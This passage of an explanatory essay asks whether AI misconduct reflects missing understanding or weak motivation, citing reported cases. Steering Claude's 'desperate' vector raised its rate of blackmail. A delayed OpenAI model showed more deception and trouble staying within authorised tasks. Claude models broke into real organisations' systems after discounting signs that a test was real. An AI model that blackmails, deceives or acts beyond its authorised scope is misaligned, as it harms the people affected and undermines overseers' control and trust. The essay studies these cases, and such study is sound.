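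Anthropic's experiments on emotion vectors are evidence that a model's conduct can change while its knowledge stays the same. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude much more likely to resort to blackmail, but gave it no new information about whether blackmail is wrong. The change might also have affected how Claude judged the situation, as desperation can in people, so the experiment doesn't completely separate understanding from motivation.

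Strong models have also behaved badly when nobody was adjusting their internal states. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within the tasks people had authorised.

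GPT-6.1 Astra was the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models then available, so good conduct evidently doesn't improve automatically from one version to the next. The reports don't establish why the model misbehaved. To deceive someone, a system usually must track what that person believes, which takes some social understanding. But the model could have known that deception was wrong and done it anyway, or failed to recognise its actions as deception.

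The other case involves Anthropic's Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which they broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

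A person who sincerely believed that a break-in was only an exercise wouldn't be acting from bad motives, so the incidents don't show that Claude was willing to harm anyone. The models may still have been reckless, like a hunter who doesn't want to shoot a walker but doesn't care enough about the possibility to look before firing at a rustling bush. Or they may just have been bad at judging whether a situation was real. Researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by asking the same models, outside any test, whether someone should make sure that a target is simulated before attacking it. If the models reliably said yes and recognised the warning signs when shown them, but still pressed on during their own tasks, they would understand what they should do without being motivated enough to do it.
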